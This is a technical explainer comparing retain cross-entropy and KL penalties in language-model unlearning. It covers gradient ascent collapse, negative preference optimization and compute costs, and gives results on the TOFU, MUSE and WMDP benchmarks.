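# Retain terms in language-model unlearning: cross-entropy on retained data or a KL penalty to the original model

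## Why lowering the likelihood of text requires a retain term

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. A person may ask for private details to be deleted, a publisher may object to a model that recites its books, or a developer may want to remove knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. The cleanest solution would be to retrain the model without that data. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call this generally infeasible because the training data are so large and outside auditors often have no access to them. Most practical methods instead briefly fine-tune the existing model.

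The original model is the model before unlearning. The forget set is the text, or the question-answer pairs, to remove. The retain set is data the method uses to preserve the rest of the model's behaviour. In the textbook definition it is all the training data except the forget set, but in practice it is a sample of that data or a substitute for it. Where possible, researchers compare the unlearned model with a retrained model, which is trained without the forget set. A retrained model is mostly available in experiments where researchers added the forget set to a model themselves and can repeat the training without it.

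Many methods minimize a sum of two losses:

```
L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ · L_retain(θ)
```

Here θ stands for the model's weights and λ is the retain weight. The forget loss falls as the forget set becomes less likely under the model. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) lists two typical retain terms, ordinary cross-entropy on retained examples and a KL penalty that grows as the model's next-token probabilities move away from those of the original model. Setting λ = 0 leaves only the forget loss, which shows what the retain term has to prevent.

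### Gradient ascent and collapse

A language model learns a passage by gradient descent on its negative log-probability. Gradient ascent (GA) runs this backwards on the forget set. Written as a loss to minimize, it is

```
L_GA(θ) = E[ log π_θ(y|x) ]
```

where π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the current model assigns to the text y after the prompt x, and E is the average over the forget set. The original model learned from forget and retain data together, so reversing the forget part ought to leave roughly what the retain data alone would have produced. At best this holds for the first few steps.

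One problem is that the loss has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a probability goes to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. Cutting the probability of a passage from 1 to 0.001 lowers the loss by 6.9. Cutting it from 10^-12 to 10^-15 lowers the loss by the same amount, although nobody reading the model's output could notice the second change.

The gradient does not fade as the model forgets, either. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and turns these scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability p, the derivative of log p with respect to that token's logit is 1 − p. This is 0.01 for a token the model has memorized (p = 0.99) and 0.9999 for one it has already "forgotten" (p = 0.0001). The downward push on the logit therefore grows as the model forgets, when it should shrink.

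*Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) gives this derivative as the reason for leaving plain GA out of a comparison of 14 methods. In its GA run, the loss on retained text exploded within tens of steps, model utility reached 0.000 and the output became noise. This failure is usually called catastrophic collapse, or just collapse, a term from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) in *Negative Preference Optimization*. In their experiments, the general ability of a GA-trained model quickly dropped to zero, while its resemblance to a retrained model on the forget set improved briefly and then declined. When they removed two fictitious authors from a 7-billion-parameter model, GA performed best at the sixth gradient step. Stopping early is therefore the standard defence, but they found no discernible pattern in when to stop.

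Lowering the likelihood of the forget set can also harm other text because the same weights produce both, and because a forget set is mostly ordinary language. A biography to be forgotten contains a name and a birthplace, but also many articles, verbs and stock phrases. Qiu and colleagues point out that a substantial share of the tokens in such a corpus has nothing to do with the target knowledge. GA lowers the probability of these tokens too. It also doesn't specify where the lost probability should go, so when the right name becomes less likely, the objective doesn't favor another name over a comma in its place.

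*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., 2025) argues that if the forget and retain data are statistically dependent, no method can change a model's behavior on one without changing its behavior on the other. It shows that in logistic regression, combining ascent on the forget data with descent on the retain data can leave the model further from the retrained model than it was originally, so doing nothing would have been better. Logistic regression is very different from a language model, but text almost certainly has this dependence, since any two English documents share most of their grammar.

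Their result also means that adding a retain term does not necessarily fix an unbounded forget loss. The sum of GA and retain cross-entropy is still unbounded below unless each further cut in the forget probabilities raises the weighted retain loss by at least as much as it lowers the forget loss. Whether it does depends on the data and on λ. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* describes GA with a retain term as converging to a stationary point where the two gradients balance. In a small synthetic classification task with both terms at weight 1, Zhang and colleagues instead found that the distance from the retrained model on retain data kept growing. Both observations can be right, and they suggest repairing the forget loss as well as adding the retain term.

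### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues made that repair by borrowing from direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They kept the rejected answer, which is the forget text, and dropped the preferred one. Negative preference optimization (NPO) minimizes

```
L_NPO(θ) = (2/β) · E[ log(1 + r^β) ],    r = π_θ(y|x) / π_original(y|x)
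```

The ratio r is the probability of the whole sequence under the current model divided by its probability under the original model, and β is a positive constant. The loss approaches zero as r approaches zero, so it is bounded below, unlike the GA loss.

Differentiating shows what happens on the way down. The gradient of (2/β) log(1 + r^β) is 2r^β/(1 + r^β) times the gradient of log r. The original model is fixed, so the gradient of log r is just the gradient of log π_θ(y|x), which is GA's gradient. For each example, then, NPO is GA multiplied by a weight:

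```
W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)
```

At the start, r = 1 and W = 1, so the two methods take the same first step. The table shows how the weight decreases for β = 0.1. The last column converts r to a typical change per token in a 100-token sequence.

| r, whole sequence | r^0.1 | Weight W | Average ratio per token (100 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 10^-5 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
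| 10^-10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| 10^-20 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.63 |

At β = 0.1, a passage that has become a hundred times less likely still receives about three quarters of the weight it would have under GA. Once r is small, the weight W is close to 2r^β, so the sequence probability has to fall about a thousandfold (2^10) to halve W. Sequence probabilities can fall that far quickly because they are products over tokens. When the average token has kept 63% of its original probability, W is close to zero for a 100-token answer, but it is still 0.77 for a 10-token answer, where r = 0.01. W therefore depends on length as well as on β, which matters when a setting chosen for short answers is reused on long documents. A larger β makes W fall sooner. At β = 1, W is already 0.02 when r = 0.01. As β goes to zero, W approaches 1 and NPO turns back into GA.

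Zhang and colleagues also proved a theorem about how fast the parameters drift from their starting values. In a two-class logistic model trained with plain gradient descent on the forget loss alone, the drift grows in proportion to the number of steps under GA, but only with the logarithm of the number of steps under NPO.

The theorem applies only when there are no more forget examples than input dimensions and the examples' inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another. Question-answer pairs built on one template don't meet the second condition. The proof measures drift by the change in the model's scores on the forget examples, so its bound doesn't cover damage to retained data. Under NPO, the drift is slow but has no limit.

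The theorem also differs from practice because language-model experiments mostly use AdamW, which rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients. If the forget loss is the only loss and its gradient shrinks everywhere at once, AdamW can undo much of the shrinking. With a retain term, the forget gradient shrinks relative to the retain gradient as W falls, so the retain gradient takes over the direction of the update. This is an inference from how AdamW works, and none of these papers test it directly, but it fits what happens to NPO without a retain term.

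That evidence comes from *MUSE* (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which fixed β at 0.1 and ran NPO with and without a retain term on news articles and on the Harry Potter books. Without the retain term, the model's score on questions about retained text fell from 55.2 to 0 on the news and from 66.9 to 0 on the books. GA alone also scored 0 on both. Shi and colleagues stopped each run at the first epoch in which utility fell below that of the retrained model, so the runs were not unusually long. A bounded forget loss slows the damage, but only a term computed on data worth keeping can distinguish harmless directions of change from harmful ones.

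### What TOFU, MUSE and WMDP measure

Three benchmarks supply most of the evidence on retain terms, and each stands in for a different reason to unlearn.

The usual test for privacy is *TOFU*, for which Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. They then fine-tuned models on all the pairs. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data), and the retain set covers the rest. Because the invented authors appear nowhere in pretraining, fine-tuning on the retain set alone yields a true retrained model, one that has never seen the forget set.

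TOFU measures forgetting by how closely the unlearned model resembles that retrained model. For every forget question, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio, which is the average probability of five wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrased right answer, all adjusted for length. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares the distribution of these ratios in the two models, and its p-value is the "forget quality". Higher is better. Above 0.05 the test does not distinguish the two models, whereas a Llama-2-7B model that had learned all 200 authors scored about 10^-19 on the 10% forget set. "Model utility" is the harmonic mean of nine scores, so a single score near zero makes it low. The nine scores are three measures, each taken on the retained authors, on real authors and on general facts about the world: answer probability, word overlap with the reference answer (ROUGE) and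 truth ratio.

Maini and colleagues could also see from the graded evaluation sets how damage spreads. When they unlearned ten authors with GA plus retain cross-entropy, ROUGE fell sharply on the retained fictitious authors, less on real authors, and hardly at all on world facts.

MUSE covers copyright and privacy with real text. Its news corpus has a forget set of BBC articles (0.8 million tokens) and a retain set of other BBC articles (1.6 million), all from after August 2023. Its books corpus has the Harry Potter series (1.1 million tokens) as the forget set and pages from a fan wiki about the series (0.5 million) as the retain set. Shi and colleagues took models that had not seen this text and fine-tuned them on it, so a retrained model exists here too.

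MUSE measures forgetting in three ways. Verbatim memory is how closely the model continues a passage when given its opening. Knowledge memory is how well it answers questions about the text. Privacy leakage is how much better or worse an attacker can tell forget text from text that was never in training when using the unlearned model instead of the retrained one. MUSE measures utility with the same knowledge score on the retain set, so it reflects nearby knowledge rather than general ability. Two more criteria track how utility holds up as the forget set grows and as removal requests arrive one after another.

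*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses 3,668 four-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover information that leads to or is closely related to dangerous knowledge, because publishing the dangerous knowledge would defeat the purpose. To check that the proxy works, Li and colleagues also tested models on 122 biosecurity questions that were too sensitive to release. Models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

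The forget set in WMDP is a corpus of documents related to its questions, with biology papers from PubMed and security material from GitHub. The questions themselves are not in the forget set, so unlearning has to generalize to them from the documents. Li and colleagues unlearned only biosecurity and cybersecurity; for chemistry, they were unsure that the benefit outweighed the loss of general ability. The goal is to lower accuracy on the WMDP questions to about 25%, the level of random guessing, while keeping scores up on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and MT-Bench, a test of conversation. The knowledge comes from pretraining, so there is no model retrained without it for comparison. Li and colleagues' own method changes the model's internal activations instead of the likelihood of text, but it also adds a weighted retain term to a forget loss. Later work has kept this setup. For example,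 *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses the WMDP documents as the forget set and the WikiText corpus of Wikipedia articles as the retain set, and measures accuracy on WMDP and MMLU.

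## The two retain terms: formulas, gradients and cost

Both retain terms start from the same calculation. The current model reads a passage from the retain set and, at each position, gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Call this list of probabilities p. The original model, reading the same preceding text, produces another list, p0. The passage itself supplies y, the token that does come next. Retain cross-entropy compares p with y, and the KL penalty compares p with p0:

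```
retain cross-entropy = average over positions of   −log p(y)
KL penalty           = average over positions of   Σ_v p0(v) · log( p0(v) / p(v) )
```

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Retain cross-entropy reaches zero only if the model gives every retained token a probability of 1, which no model does on ordinary text. The KL penalty is zero when the two models give the same probabilities, so it starts at zero and rises as unlearning changes the model. The penalty at each position does not depend on the token y that appears there, but y is part of the context for later positions.

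The formulas don't specify which token positions to include. In TOFU's baselines, Maini and colleagues average cross-entropy over the answer tokens only, but they average the KL penalty over the question tokens as well, so swapping one term for the other changes both the loss and the tokens it covers. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) computes its KL penalty on the response tokens only and sums the values instead of averaging them. A 100-token response therefore contributes 100 times its per-token average, so the same retain weight can have very different effects in two papers.

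### Origins and names

Maini and colleagues call the combination of GA and retain cross-entropy "gradient difference" and credit it to *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and Stone, 2022), but that paper doesn't contain such a loss. It deals with image classifiers that learn a series of tasks and may later have to forget one of them. Its method trains a separate copy of the network for each task that might need forgetting, then deletes the copy on request. Two of its comparison methods come closest to gradient difference. They push the predictions on the forgotten task towards a uniform distribution while continuing to train on stored examples of the other tasks.

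Liu and colleagues list three options for the loss on stored examples: cross-entropy with the true label, the KL divergence between the model's current and stored predictions, and the squared difference between current and stored logits. The first two correspond to the two retain terms. All three come from continual learning, which aims to stop a network from accidentally forgetting old tasks as it learns new ones.

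Classification research has its own version of gradient difference. *LoTUS* (2025) describes a baseline called NegGrad+, which continues training on the full training set but reverses the sign of the gradient for the forget samples.

Yao and colleagues made early use of the KL penalty for language models in their work on harmful answers. They found that about 1,000 batches of GA stopped a 1.3-billion-parameter model from giving such answers, but the model then replied to ordinary factual questions with nonsense. They reported that cross-entropy on normal data did not maintain normal performance well, and that keeping the output distribution close to the original model's worked best. They took the idea from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which commonly includes a similar penalty. Their full loss also trained the model to give random answers to the forget prompts. *Does Unlearning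 Truly Unlearn?* (2024), which calls the method LLMU, dropped the random-answer part as better suited to question-answer data and kept GA with the KL penalty.

A loss can also include both terms. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Chen and Yang that adds retain cross-entropy and a KL penalty to GA, along with a reward for moving away from the original model on the forget set.

Names for the two terms vary between papers. Zhang and colleagues write retain cross-entropy as L_RT and the KL penalty as K_RT. Yao and colleagues write the KL penalty as L_nor. Maini and colleagues call GA with a KL penalty "KL minimization". *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) has baselines called GradDiff and KL-Div. In names such as NPO-GDR and NPO-KLR, the suffix GDR stands for retain cross-entropy and KLR for the KL penalty. GD can mean gradient difference, but in ByteDance's *LLM Unlearning* (2023), the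 code that accompanies Yao and colleagues' paper, it means ordinary gradient descent.

A KL term may also apply to the forget set, where it serves a different purpose, so it helps to check which data the formula uses. In Yao and colleagues' paper, one sentence applies the divergence to the forget prompts, but the equation applies it to normal data.

### Gradients with respect to the logits

On a given passage, each term's gradient for the weights is its gradient for the logits multiplied by the sensitivity of the logits to the weights. That sensitivity doesn't depend on the loss, so if both terms cover the same positions, their weight gradients can differ only because their logit gradients differ.

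Let z(k) be the logit of token k. The derivative of log p given earlier for GA covered only the token's own logit. With the other logits included, it is

```
∂ log p(v) / ∂z(k)  =  1 − p(k)   if k = v
                       −p(k)      otherwise
```

Let e_y be the list that has 1 at the observed token and 0 everywhere else. The gradient of −log p(y) with respect to all the logits is then

```
cross-entropy:   p − e_y
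```

For the KL penalty, split the logarithm. The part Σ p0(v) log p0(v) doesn't depend on the current model and drops out. What remains, −Σ p0(v) log p(v), is cross-entropy averaged over all possible next tokens, each weighted by its probability under the original model. Its gradient is the same weighted average of p − e_v, which comes to

```
forward KL:      p − p0
```

This is "forward" KL because it runs from the original model to the current one. Some papers swap the two models. The resulting "reverse" KL is Σ p(v) log(p(v)/p0(v)), and its gradient for token k is

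```
reverse KL:      p(k) · [ log( p(k)/p0(k) ) − KL(p‖p0) ]
```

where KL(p‖p0) is the value of the reverse KL itself. Cross-entropy and forward KL differ by a simple amount:

```
p − e_y  =  (p − p0)  +  (p0 − e_y)
```

So the cross-entropy gradient is the forward KL gradient plus an extra term that pulls the model towards the retained text. This term depends only on the original model's prediction and the observed token, so it is present before the model has drifted and stays the same at that position throughout unlearning.

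In this example, the vocabulary has three tokens. The original model gave them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and unlearning has changed these to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The next token in the retained passage is token 2. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient from the logits, so a negative entry raises that token's logit. The last three rows show the probabilities after one step of size 1 directly on the logits.

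| | Token 1 | Token 2 (observed) | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, p0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Current model, p | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cross-entropy gradient | 0.4 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| Forward KL gradient | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Reverse KL gradient | −0.23 | −0.05 | 0.28 |
| p after a cross-entropy step | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| p after a forward KL step | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| p after a reverse KL step | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

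Token 2 already has the same probability as in the original model. A cross-entropy step still raises it to 0.55, because token 2 is the one in the passage, and lowers the other two. Token 1, which had already lost probability during unlearning, loses more. The forward KL between the two models rises from 0.13 to 0.28, so by this measure the step moves the model further from the original. A step on either KL moves probability from token 3 back to token 1 and leaves token 2 almost unchanged.

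If the same step starts at p = p0, before any unlearning, both KL gradients are zero. The cross-entropy gradient is (0.6, −0.7, 0.1), and one step changes the probabilities to 0.32, 0.59 and 0.09. A KL penalty therefore leaves GA's first update unchanged and affects updates only once the model has moved, while retain cross-entropy acts from the first update. Whether either term can stop GA from diverging depends largely on the retain weight.

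The large extra pull at a single position can average out if the same context recurs. If a context appeared many times in the retain set and continued with the three tokens 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, the average of e_y would be p0 and the extra pull would cancel. If the continuations followed other frequencies q, the average cross-entropy gradient would be p − q, and the model would move towards the retain set's own statistics. In practice, a long context almost never appears twice, so the model trains on the same single continuation in every epoch. Several epochs on a small retain set can therefore make the model memorise the passages.

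At best, the KL penalty makes the model match the original's behavior on the retain set, including its mistakes. Retain cross-entropy can make the model better at the retained text than the original was. The difference also affects forgetting. Suppose token 1 in the example is a name from the forget set, and the original model gave it a high probability even though the passage contains a different name. The forward KL step raises the forgotten name's probability from 0.40 to 0.47, while the cross-entropy step lowers it to 0.24. How often this happens depends on how often the retain set contains contexts that make an answer from the forget set likely.

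### Text the original model has memorized

The size of the extra pull depends only on how well the original model predicts the retained token. The absolute values of the entries in p0 − e_y sum to 2(1 − p0(y)), which is 0.02 when the original model gives the token a probability of 0.99, 1.4 in the example above, and 1.9 when the probability is 0.05. The two terms therefore have almost the same gradient on memorized text but very different gradients on text that the original model predicts poorly. A single passage usually contains both well-predicted and poorly predicted tokens. For example, the second half of a long word may be nearly certain, while the first word of a new sentence may be hard to predict.

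TOFU is close to the memorized case. Maini and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised the ROUGE overlap between Llama-2-7B's answers about the fictitious authors and the reference answers from 0.36 to 0.98. For Phi-1.5, a smaller model, the overlap rose from 0.44 to 0.87. ROUGE compares generated words, so these scores don't show that p0(y) is near 1. But a model that reproduces almost the whole answer by always choosing its most likely token must rank nearly every answer token first. Retain cross-entropy and the KL penalty should then behave similarly on those answers, more so for Llama-2-7B than for Phi-1.5.

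Of the two terms, only the KL penalty covers the question tokens in TOFU. Maini and colleagues also left these tokens out of the fine-tuning loss, so fine-tuning didn't train the model to predict them. If the two terms score differently on TOFU, part of the gap may come from the question tokens.

A tie between the two terms on TOFU is weak evidence about how they compare on retain data that the original model has not memorized. WikiText, which some experiments with WMDP use as the retain set, consists largely of names, dates and wordings that a model can't predict with confidence. Retain cross-entropy on WikiText trains the model further on Wikipedia, while the KL penalty discourages changes to the model's predictions.

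### Which way the KL penalty runs

Forward and reverse KL have nearly the same gradient while the two models are close. The gradients are similar even in the example above, where token 3 has tripled in probability. They become clearly different when one of the models gives a token almost no probability.

Suppose unlearning has cut the probability of token 1 from 0.6 to 0.001, and tokens 2 and 3 share the rest in their original proportion of three to one. The forward KL gradient for token 1 is −0.60, which pushes its probability strongly back up. The reverse KL gradient for token 1 is only −0.007, and those for the other tokens are similarly small. Because the reverse gradient is multiplied by p(k), reverse KL does little to restore a token that has almost vanished.

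In the opposite case, the original model gave a junk token a probability of one in a million and the unlearned model gives it 0.3, with the other tokens scaled down in proportion. The gradient for the junk token is then 0.3 under forward KL and 2.7 under reverse KL. Both kinds of error occur when a model collapses, since sensible tokens lose probability and meaningless ones gain it. Yao and colleagues chose forward KL because it forces the unlearned model to cover everything the original model could produce.

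| Source | Direction | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, equation | Forward (original to current) | Response tokens, summed |
| ByteDance, code | Forward, plus a constant | All positions, averaged |
| Maini and colleagues, equation | Forward | Question and answer, averaged |
| Zhang and colleagues, equation | Reverse (current to original) | Response given the prompt |
| Liu and colleagues, equation | Reverse (current to stored) | One class prediction per image |

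Papers are inconsistent or unclear about the direction of the KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues define K_RT as the reverse KL but list it as part of Yao and colleagues' loss, which uses the forward KL. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* describes the same penalty as the divergence "between the unlearning model and normal model", which fits either direction. The name KL-Div in *Unlearning That Lasts* doesn't specify the direction either.

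The formula in Zhang and colleagues compares distributions over whole responses. Taken literally, a reverse KL of this kind is an average over responses sampled from the current model, so each update would require generating text. The token-by-token versions need much less computation because they use the retained passage as the context at every position. But they constrain the model only after contexts like those in the retain set, so the constraint no longer applies once the model has begun to write something odd.

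Released code is better evidence of what an experiment ran than a formula is. The KL is forward if the original model's probabilities multiply the logarithm. Argument order in code can mislead, because the common library function `kl_div` computes forward KL when it receives the current model's log-probabilities first and the original model's distribution second, the reverse of their order in the written formula.

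ByteDance's script does match the paper on the direction of the KL. It computes −Σ p0(v) log p(v), which is the forward KL plus the entropy of p0, a measure of the original model's uncertainty. The entropy is constant, so the gradient is still p − p0, but the logged divergence starts at that entropy instead of at zero. Someone who mistook it for the true KL would think the model had drifted before the first update.

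Other details of the script do change the strength of the penalty:

- It averages over every position, including the prompt and any padding that fills short texts up to a common length. If half the positions in a batch are padding, they supply half of the average.
- It adds 10^-12 to each probability before taking the logarithm. This avoids the logarithm of zero, but a token whose probability has fallen far below 10^-12 then gets almost no push back up.
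- It puts only the current model into training mode. In a model with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, the two sets of predictions differ slightly even when the weights are identical.

### Compute and memory

A common estimate for a model with N parameters is 2N arithmetic operations per token for a forward pass and 4N for a backward pass. Training on a retained token with cross-entropy therefore takes about 6N operations. The KL penalty also needs the original model's prediction for that token, which takes another forward pass and brings the total to 8N. NPO needs the same extra forward pass on the forget set, because its loss contains the original model's probability of the forget text. The table gives the total for one forget token plus one retained token, which is roughly the ratio that TOFU's sampling produces.

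| Forget loss | With retain cross-entropy | With KL penalty | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 12N | 14N | 17% |
| NPO, reference pass at every step | 14N | 16N | 14% |
| NPO, reference values stored in advance | 12N | 14N | 17% |

The KL penalty adds relatively more compute with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. The backward pass skips most of the weight gradients, so the compute for training on a token is about 4N, and the KL penalty raises the total for GA from 8N to 10N, or 25%.

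The original model also takes up memory. A 7-billion-parameter model occupies 14 GB at 16 bits per weight. A frozen copy needs no gradients or optimizer state, so it adds much less than a second model in training would. LoRA can avoid the copy, since switching off the added matrices restores the model they were added to. If the original model was itself trained with LoRA, its LoRA matrices can stay in memory as a second set. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes this option for a related preference-training method, where the user names one set of matrices to train and another to use as the reference. ByteDance's script loads a second full model even when the user turns LoRA on.

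Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the logits for a batch of 4,096 tokens take 524 MB at 32 bits each. With a vocabulary of 128,000, they take about 2.1 GB. Cross-entropy needs only the current model's logits, but the KL penalty also needs the original model's. The documentation for PyTorch, a machine-learning library, describes a forward KL loss that takes both models' logits in chunks, eight by default. This loss also skips positions that the user marks to be ignored and averages over the rest, which avoids the padding problem in ByteDance's script.

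Another option is to run the original model over the retain set once, store its logits and then remove it from memory. This takes little storage for Liu and colleagues, whose digit classifier has ten logits per image, but a language model has one logit per vocabulary entry at every position. MUSE's news retain set has 1.6 million tokens, and storing 32,000 logits for each at 16 bits would take about 102 GB, seven times the size of the 7-billion-parameter model. Storing logits for only the 50 most likely tokens at each position would cut this to about half a gigabyte. The penalty would then be approximate, and its designer would have to decide how to handle the probability of all the other tokens.

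Storing the original model's outputs also saves computation only if the same passages are drawn repeatedly. For TOFU's largest forget set, Maini and colleagues draw one retained example for each of 400 forget examples in each of five epochs. With 2,000 draws from a retain set of 3,600, most examples are drawn once or not at all, so running the original model on every draw takes about as much computation as storing its outputs.

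NPO already uses the original model, so if that model stays in memory, the KL penalty requires no further copy of the weights. It does require an extra forward pass of the original model over every retained batch, because NPO runs that model only on the forget set. The penalty also needs the model's full next-token distribution at every position, whereas NPO needs only one number per forget example, the probability of the whole text.

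A practitioner can compute NPO's reference values before training starts, which for TOFU's largest forget set means storing only 400 numbers. If the retain term is cross-entropy, unlearning then doesn't require a separate copy of the original model in memory. A KL penalty does require one, unless the practitioner uses LoRA or stored logits instead.

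## Choosing between the two terms

Published comparisons of the two retain terms disagree. On TOFU, NPO with retain cross-entropy performed best as the forget set grew. On MUSE, the KL penalty preserved more of the retained knowledge in every pair of runs, and a study of gradients on TOFU also found KL better. The experiments used different measures of success and stopped training at different points, which explains much of the disagreement.

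### Gradient ascent on TOFU

Maini and colleagues tested GA with each term, at a weight of 1, on Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5. They trained for five epochs with AdamW, at a learning rate of 10^-5 and a batch size of 32. Neither term produced a useful model. With two authors forgotten (1%), the utility of Llama-2-7B looked stable, but forget quality never rose above 0.01, and no method exceeded 0.05 even after ten epochs. With ten or twenty authors forgotten, some runs reached a higher forget quality, but utility fell severely. After two epochs with the KL penalty, Llama-2-7B answered a question about a forgotten author with a fragment that ended in one repeated word.

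Maini and colleagues compared gradient ascent (GA) alone with gradient difference and concluded that a retain term helps. This comparison doesn't show which retain term is better.

Judging by their gradients, the two terms should perform about equally here, because Llama-2-7B had memorized most of the retained answers. The runs were also short. Two authors make 40 question-answer pairs, so five epochs at a batch size of 32 give about six updates. The KL penalty has no effect on the first update and little drift to correct in the next few. With twenty authors there are about 62 updates, enough for GA to seriously damage the model under either term. Replacing GA with a bounded loss is therefore more urgent than choosing its retain term.

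### Negative preference optimization on TOFU

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama-2-7B-chat, adding NPO both alone and with each retain term. They trained for ten epochs, averaged the results over five seeds, and plotted each method at the epoch where its forget quality peaked. The GA combinations again had weights of 1.

When the model had to forget 1% of the data, all three NPO variants had near-perfect forget quality and competitive utility. At 5%, only the NPO variants had a forget quality above 0.05. At 10%, only NPO with retain cross-entropy combined a forget quality above 0.05 with well-preserved utility. It was also the only method above 0.05 at 20% and 30%. At 50%, its forget quality fell to about 10^-3, which was still much higher than that of the other methods. GA stayed below 0.05 from 5% upwards, whichever term was added to it.

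The two terms differ only at 10% and above, and some of that difference may come from the test. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test used to measure forget quality becomes stricter as the number of questions grows. For two samples of n questions each, the p-value drops below 0.05 once the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions exceeds roughly 1.36 · √(2/n).

| Share forgotten | Questions tested | Largest gap that still passes |
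|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0.30 |
| 5% | 200 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 300 (the sampling limit) | 0.11 |

A method whose gap stayed at 0.12 would pass at 5% and fail at 10% without getting worse. "Above 0.05" doesn't show whether NPO with KL missed the threshold by a little or a lot.

Averaging over seeds adds another uncertainty, because if one seed scores 0.5 and the other four score almost zero, the mean is 0.1, which counts as a pass. Choosing the peak epoch also uses information that a practitioner lacks, since measuring forget quality requires a retrained model. This matters less for NPO than for GA, because NPO's forget quality reached a plateau and stayed there.

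Still, cross-entropy has the more suitable target when success means resembling the retrained model, so it should do well by this measure. The retrained model was fine-tuned on the retain set with cross-entropy, and a cross-entropy retain term continues the same training. The KL penalty is lowest at the original model, which was also trained on the forget set.

Zhang and colleagues were surprised that raising the weight of the cross-entropy term improved utility and, at first, forget quality too. In a related explanation, they conjecture that the term preserves answer templates and sentence structure while NPO removes the specific facts. The model then gives a fluent answer with the wrong name in it, as a retrained model does when asked about an author it has never seen.

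### The gradient-effect study

*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared unlearning losses by their gradients and called the KL penalty a promising choice to pair with NPO. The comparison used Llama-2-7B and TOFU's 5% forget set, a size at which the NPO experiments had shown no clear difference between the two terms.

Their measure, the gradient effect, takes some loss R that describes performance, such as the average negative log-probability of retained answers, and an unlearning loss L. It is the inner product of their gradients:

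```
G = ∇R(θ) · ∇L(θ)
R(θ − η∇L) ≈ R(θ) − ηG
```

The second line is the first-order approximation for one small gradient-descent step of size η. If G is positive, the step lowers R and so improves the model on that data, and if G is negative, it makes the model worse. A good unlearning loss has a strongly negative G when R is measured on the forget set, and a G of zero or more on the retain set. Because gradients add, G for a combined loss is the forget loss's G plus λ times the retain term's G. G can be computed at every step and for separate layers, so it shows when and where damage occurs, while a final score gives only the total.

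On the retained text, this measure favors cross-entropy almost by construction. If R is the negative log-probability of the same retained tokens, the gradient of cross-entropy is ∇R, so cross-entropy contributes the squared length of ∇R, which is never negative. The KL penalty contributes zero at the first step, and its later contributions can be positive or negative. In the earlier three-token example, the inner product of the two logit gradients is −0.02, so the forward KL step slightly lowers the observed token's probability.

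Any advantage for KL must therefore come from the forget set, from retained text outside the batch, or from later in training, when the two runs have reached different weights.

The two evaluations are likely to disagree on the forget set. Suppose a retain term restores the template of an answer, such as "The author's father worked as a", without restoring the occupation that follows. The likelihood of the whole forgotten answer rises, so some of the unlearning has been undone as measured by the gradient effect. But forget quality can improve, because a retrained model would also produce the template.

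The gradient effect also describes only one small step of plain gradient descent, while these experiments use AdamW. A term can have a better gradient effect at most steps and still produce a worse model after ten epochs. Evidence strong enough to decide between retain terms therefore has to come from finished models. The gradient effect is useful for finding out why one of those models failed.

### What MUSE found

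MUSE tests the same four combinations on real text. Shi and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter models and the AdamW optimizer, with a learning rate of 10^-5 and a batch size of 32. The scores below come from their July 2024 preprint. An unlearned model should score no higher than the retrained model on "verbatim" and "forget knowledge", score high on "retain knowledge", and have leakage near zero.

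| | Epoch used | Verbatim | Forget knowledge | Retain knowledge | Privacy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **News** | | | | | |
| Original model | – | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8 |
| Retrained model | – | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0.0 |
| GA + cross-entropy | 7 | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 | 108.1 |
| GA + KL | 10 | 27.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 | −96.1 |
| NPO + cross-entropy | 10 | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 | 105.8 |
| NPO + KL | 10 | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 | −95.8 |
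| **Books** | | | | | |
| Original model | – | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 | −57.5 |
| Retrained model | – | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| GA + cross-entropy | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.7 | −26.5 |
| GA + KL | 5 | 16.0 | 21.9 | 37.2 | −40.2 |
| NPO + cross-entropy | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.8 | −30.8 |
| NPO + KL | 4 | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 | −43.5 |

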